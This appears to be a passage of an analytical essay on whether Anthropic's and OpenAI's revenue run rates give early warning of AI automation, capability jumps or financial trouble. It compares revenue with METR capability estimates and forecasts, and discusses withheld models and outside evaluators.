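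Trading is a similar case at an earlier stage. The share of Anthropic's API traffic used for automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled between November and February, as did the share used for automated sales outreach. PPC Land describes people as largely absent from both. But the trading tasks Anthropic lists include proposing investments and informing traders about the market, which leave the decision to a trader, and they don't include placing orders.

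AI companies earn several times as much from coding as from customer support, but AI used for support is more likely to affect customers before anyone checks its work. A firm could spend $50,000 a month on coding agents whose every change an engineer reviews, and $500 a month on a support system that nobody reviews.

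## Revenue as an early warning indicator

Revenue can be worth watching for sudden change even if it is a poor measure of how deeply firms use AI. If the run rate reliably jumped a few months before AI changed something important, governments and firms could use the jump to prepare. Anthropic's figures since the start of 2025 allow a rough test of whether it does.

### What people want warning of

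Revenue should help warn of rapid automation, in which AI takes over work faster than firms and workers can adjust, because someone usually pays for the AI that does the work. Total revenue is little use for judging the risk that an outage or a government order could halt work at thousands of firms that depend on too few suppliers. That risk depends on how few companies collect the revenue and how quickly customers could switch. Revenue also may not reveal a jump in dangerous capability, such as a model that is suddenly much better at breaking into computer systems, because that model might earn almost nothing.

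A slowdown in revenue growth would be the sign of a coming financial reversal. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Even if the run rate stayed at $81 billion, paying the $69.8 billion due within a year of September would leave little for staff and everything else.

A useful indicator has to move before the event and reach people in time for them to act. It should also rarely give false alarms and be hard to manipulate. Recognized revenue is hard to manipulate because companies are liable for their accounts. Run rates are easier to manipulate because a company can choose when to announce them. Anthropic published its $14 billion and $47 billion figures with funding rounds and its $30 billion figure with a computing deal. The $71 billion figure for September 30, the end of Anthropic's slowest stretch of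 growth, is Ehsan's calculation. Anthropic may have had no bad motive for these choices, but companies are more likely to publish voluntary figures after good months.

### Whether revenue moved before the models

The run rates below from the end of 2025 to May 2026 come from Willison's collection. Fortune (2026) gives $4 billion for July 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives $65 billion for the end of July 2026.

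The obvious capability measure to compare with these figures is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizons for the two models that matter most here, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Date | Run rate | Time to double, at the pace since the previous figure | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 3.5 months | Claude Code on general sale since May |
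| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about 4.5 months | Opus 4.5 out in late November, horizon about 5 hours |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | 2.2 months | Opus 4.6 out in early February, horizon about 12 hours |
| April 6 | $30 billion | 1.6 months | Mythos Preview, for selected organizations only |
| Mid-May | $47 billion | 2 months | Opus 4.8 on sale by the end of the month |
| End of July | $65 billion | 5.4 months | Fable 5 out on June 9, unavailable from June 12 to July 1 |
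| September 30 | $71 billion | 16 months | Opus 5 on sale |
| October 31 | $81 billion | 5.4 months | Opus 5.5 on sale |

In the winter of 2025–26, AI capability improved before revenue growth sped up. Opus 4.5 came out in late November, but the run rate accelerated only after the new year, and it grew fastest in the two months after Opus 4.6. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time of Opus 4.5, much as chatbots did when ChatGPT launched.

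Anthropic's February funding announcement fits that explanation. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since January 1, to over $2.5 billion. The increase, more than $1.25 billion, was at least a quarter of the $5 billion the whole company added in those six weeks. Claude Code's weekly users also doubled, so most of its growth came from new users rather than from heavier use by existing ones.

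A lag of one to three months is about what one would expect, since firms need time to try a model and roll it out, but the lag can be much longer. You and Bye argue that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more firms adopted the existing ones. A rising run rate can therefore reflect a model released months earlier.

The public learned these things in a different order. Cotra discussed the 12-hour horizon on March 5, a month before Anthropic announced its $30 billion revenue figure, so anyone following METR had earlier notice. But the horizon estimate was far less precise than the revenue figure. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the bottom of that range Opus 4.6 would have been barely better than its predecessor.

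Better evidence on capability came only in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that is right, the acceleration began before the revenue surge, but the public learned of the surge seven months before METR's estimate came out.

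Over the summer, Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which implies growth of nearly 80% in a quarter. Anthropic's run rate grew by roughly 25% in the third quarter, if it was near $57 billion at the end of June. That June estimate assumes steady growth between the May and July figures.

Revenue could still be an early indicator of capability over a longer period, because it pays for computing and attracts investors who pay for more. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If money from the spring of 2026 paid for the models of 2027, revenue would have been an indicator of them a year in advance. There are not yet enough years of data to test this.

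### An alarm at three months

Suppose a government had set an alert for whenever Anthropic's run rate was at least double its level three months earlier. Assuming steady growth between the published figures gives an estimate of the earlier level.

| Date | Run rate | Three months earlier (estimated) | Ratio | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | $6.9 billion | 2.0 | Borderline |
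| April 6 | $30 billion | $9.6 billion | 3.1 | On |
| Mid-May | $47 billion | $14.6 billion | 3.2 | On |
| End of July | $65 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.6 | Off |
| September 30 | $71 billion | $57 billion | 1.2 | Off |
| October 31 | $81 billion | $65 billion | 1.2 | Off |

The alarm might have gone off in February, depending on exactly when in July 2025 the run rate was $4 billion. It would certainly have gone off on April 6, and it would have stopped around the start of July.

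Revenue growth has so far been a false alarm about automation across the economy. The Census Bureau's AI adoption rate rose no faster than before, and studies of employment found no wave of job losses. But there is evidence of automation inside Anthropic. A September post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but an increase that large is hard to explain by generous ratings.

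The revenue signal came too late to warn of dangerous capability. Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview, which it announced the same month and judged too risky for general sale because of its hacking ability. The $30 billion came from customers using weaker models, so no one could have learned about Mythos Preview from it.

The same rule would have triggered a warning in 2023. OpenAI earned $28 million in all of 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023, according to You and Bye. Growth then slowed to about threefold a year in 2024, and no rapid automation followed. A small company can double its sales in three months without much changing anywhere else.

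Using the two companies' combined revenue would remove most of that problem and exclude the growth that Anthropic took from OpenAI. You and Bye put the combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026, about $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion by August. It grew by a factor of 1.8 in the first quarter and then nearly doubled in about four months. With estimates filling the gaps in OpenAI's figures, it almost exactly doubled between mid-February and mid-May. A sudden and historic surge in spending would therefore have been right at the threshold, where a small change in how either company counts its revenue would determine whether the indicator gives a warning.

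### Two slowdowns while models improved

Anyone judging AI progress by run rates would have concluded that it slowed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's run rate nearly stopped growing in August and September, and OpenAI's then stayed near $50 billion in October and November. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. If that refers to revenue, OpenAI had planned for a pace of a little over $60 billion a year.

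OpenAI's models kept improving, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. OpenAI's advertising business also grew in those two months, so the rest of its revenue was flat or slightly down, unless rounding hides some growth.

Lower prices explain part of both slowdowns, but little of Anthropic's, judging by its own estimate of the revenue it lost to price cuts in the third quarter. If OpenAI's prices fell as much as Ramp's average did in October, its customers could have used about a quarter more tokens without raising its revenue, but nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

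Competition explains more of the change in each company's growth. The Information reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% as demand for its newer models and enterprise products picked up. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, and in October the pattern reversed. If customers were moving between the two, either company's run rate alone would give a false impression of a boom or slump in overall AI use.

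The summer lull that Mowshowitz mentions is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI's business customers also take holidays and its run rate still rose by about 70% over the same months.

A shortage of computing is harder to rule out. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on computing and infrastructure. Short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, according to the filing, which Rijo quotes. A company with chips to spare wouldn't pay extra for more. But Anthropic also cut prices, which a company turning customers away for lack of chips would have little reason to do. It may have needed the capacity to train new models, or it may have cut prices to keep customers from leaving for Astra while it waited for more chips.

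Total demand kept growing, but more slowly. With partner sales counted in full and OpenAI flat, the two companies' combined run rate rose about 7% in October from September's $141 billion, compared with about 10% a month over the third quarter. At 7% a month, revenue would still more than double in a year.

Missed alarms are worse than false ones in a warning system. Anyone who waited for revenue to double would have had no warning from July onward, even though METR found no slowing in the models' capabilities in those months.

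### Models that customers cannot buy

The largest use of AI that revenue leaves out is AI companies' use of their own models. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026), citing Anthropic's October filing, reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Lines of code are as easy to inflate as tokens, and an engineer who ships 45 times as much code hasn't done 45 times as much useful work. METR's assessment tried to measure results rather than activity.

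*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated the speed-up in progress at about 2x, with a range from 1.3x to 3x. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. The paper also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors with less and less human help, less than a year away.

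The range is wide, though, from a modest change at 1.3 to one of the most important facts in the industry at 3. Outsiders can't narrow it down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

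None of this appeared in Anthropic's revenue, but the risk factors in the same filing gave investors some early warning. Rijo noticed that the November 2 amendment added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Eight days later the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models", but that current models had not yet shown such acceleration.

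When a developer withholds a dangerous model from general sale, the model adds almost nothing to run-rate revenue, however capable it is. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but less evidence of a practical gain in discovering them. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so revenue from that level of ability began about two months after the public learned of it.

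The delay could become permanent. In late November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest were safe to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders, some of whom think the problem is fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

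If developers did keep their best models to themselves, revenue could give the wrong signal. Suppose a company could earn $80 billion a year by using its chips to serve customers, but moves a quarter of them to its own research because its newest model has become so good at doing research. Revenue would fall to $60 billion, and an outsider would conclude that AI was stalling when it was speeding up.

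### How forecasters have used revenue

Forecasters try to predict AI companies' revenue, and they also use revenue to predict other things, such as when AI will automate research. They have done slightly better at the second.

The most prominent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that revenue was slightly ahead of it, while overall progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

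Ordinary forecasters did much worse on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for AI's scores on technical tests were mostly close, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

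| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Survey median, three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion by October |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic passes OpenAI | Mid-2026 | About April 2026 |
| Investors in August, Anthropic, end of 2026 | $100 billion to $120 billion | $81 billion with two months left |

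Early in 2026, Epoch AI projected when Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's by assuming that Anthropic's would keep growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. It called this an aggressive forecast because growth that fast often slows, and noted that Anthropic's rate had been only sevenfold a year since July 2025. From $9 billion at the start of 2026, sevenfold annual growth would have brought Anthropic to about $46 billion by the end of October, and tenfold growth to about $61 billion. The actual figure was $81 billion. Anthropic passed OpenAI around April by each company's own accounting method, but if both count sales through partners in full, they were level again in September.

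*Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65 billion ahead of expected IPO* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports investors' expectations for the end of 2026, citing the *Financial Times*. The article calls the expected range 2026 revenue, but it must refer to the run rate, because Anthropic recognized only about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months. To reach that range, the run rate would have to grow 11% to 22% a month in November and December. It grew 14% in October, so the lower half of the range is within reach.

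Judgments about revenue also go out of date quickly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and found revenue well behind the $100 billion run rate the essay had sketched. The scorecard, from June, used $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic, which had announced $47 billion the month before. By August, You and Bye put the two leading companies at a combined $105 billion, which reaches the essay's $100 billion only if that figure meant the whole industry and not a single company.

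In one case, revenue may have been a more reliable early sign than estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. In early 2026 revenue was on track with *AI 2027*'s forecast, but the research speedup was behind. The scenario forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz judged to be several months ahead of the scenario. However, METR measured the pace of progress in models rather than the speed of research, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had marked the research forecast down mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting point.

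*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a later forecast from the team behind the scenario, uses revenue and the measured speed-up from AI to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) fully automating coding would need. Anything that distorts revenue can therefore distort the forecast. If developers withhold their best models, for example, the method will make full automation look further away than it is.

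Stock prices also reflect forecasts of revenue growth. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion on $55 billion of revenue, about 45 times its sales. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported a first-day close of just over $97. At the share count implied by Ehsan's figures, that price values Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, 16 times its October run rate. Investors were paying for fast growth, but much less than in the scenario.

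### Better measures and regular reports

Lifland and Kokotajlo plan to track revenue and valuations alongside coding time horizons, other benchmarks, and studies of how much AI speeds up research. Epoch AI's public database covers revenue, funding, staff and spending on computing, and Epoch's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) adds product usage. Epoch also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. The postings could give useful warning because a company might stop advertising for engineers once its models began to replace them, though it might also stop because it was running out of money.

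These sources mostly give an outside view of developers. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that in October 2026 it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that it can't veto their reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Outside assessment is the best available answer to the problem of withheld models, because assessors can examine a model that earns no revenue. Its weakness is redaction. METR could publish its conclusion about Anthropic's research speed but not most of its reasons, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

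Without giving away their methods, developers could publish the share of their computing that goes to internal use, which would reveal when revenue is falling because successful research is taking computing away from customers. They could also publish the dates of each model's first internal use and public release, which would show whether the gap was widening. A company might reasonably object that rivals would learn something from either disclosure, but they would learn much less than from the evidence METR had to leave out.

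Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News. Under the SEC's usual timetable for a newly listed company, its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027, and its first quarterly report by mid-May. In these reports, Anthropic will disclose recognized revenue on fixed dates, whether or not the quarter was good, name or describe any customer that supplies more than 10% of revenue, and update its commitments to pay for computing. That should make it easier to see a financial reversal coming, or growing dependence on a few large customers.

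No accounting rule requires companies to report run rate or net revenue retention, so Anthropic could redefine these figures or stop publishing them when they became less flattering. Netflix stopped publishing its quarterly subscriber counts in 2025. The standard forms also don't require companies to disclose token volumes, internal use or the abilities of unreleased models. The risk factors may remain the most informative part of the filings, since shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious danger it knows about.

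The share price will respond daily, faster than any report, but it also responds to much besides revenue. Stan noted that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Traders can also learn about a slowdown before it shows up in the accounts. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news of Anthropic's weak third quarter lowered its value by only about 4%, because people already knew that its models had fallen behind.

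OpenAI will stay harder to follow. According to EconoTimes, it aims to list in the first half of 2027 and has cut the valuation it is seeking from investors to $1.25 trillion, below what it sought in September. News of the cut came three days before the report that its revenue had stopped growing.
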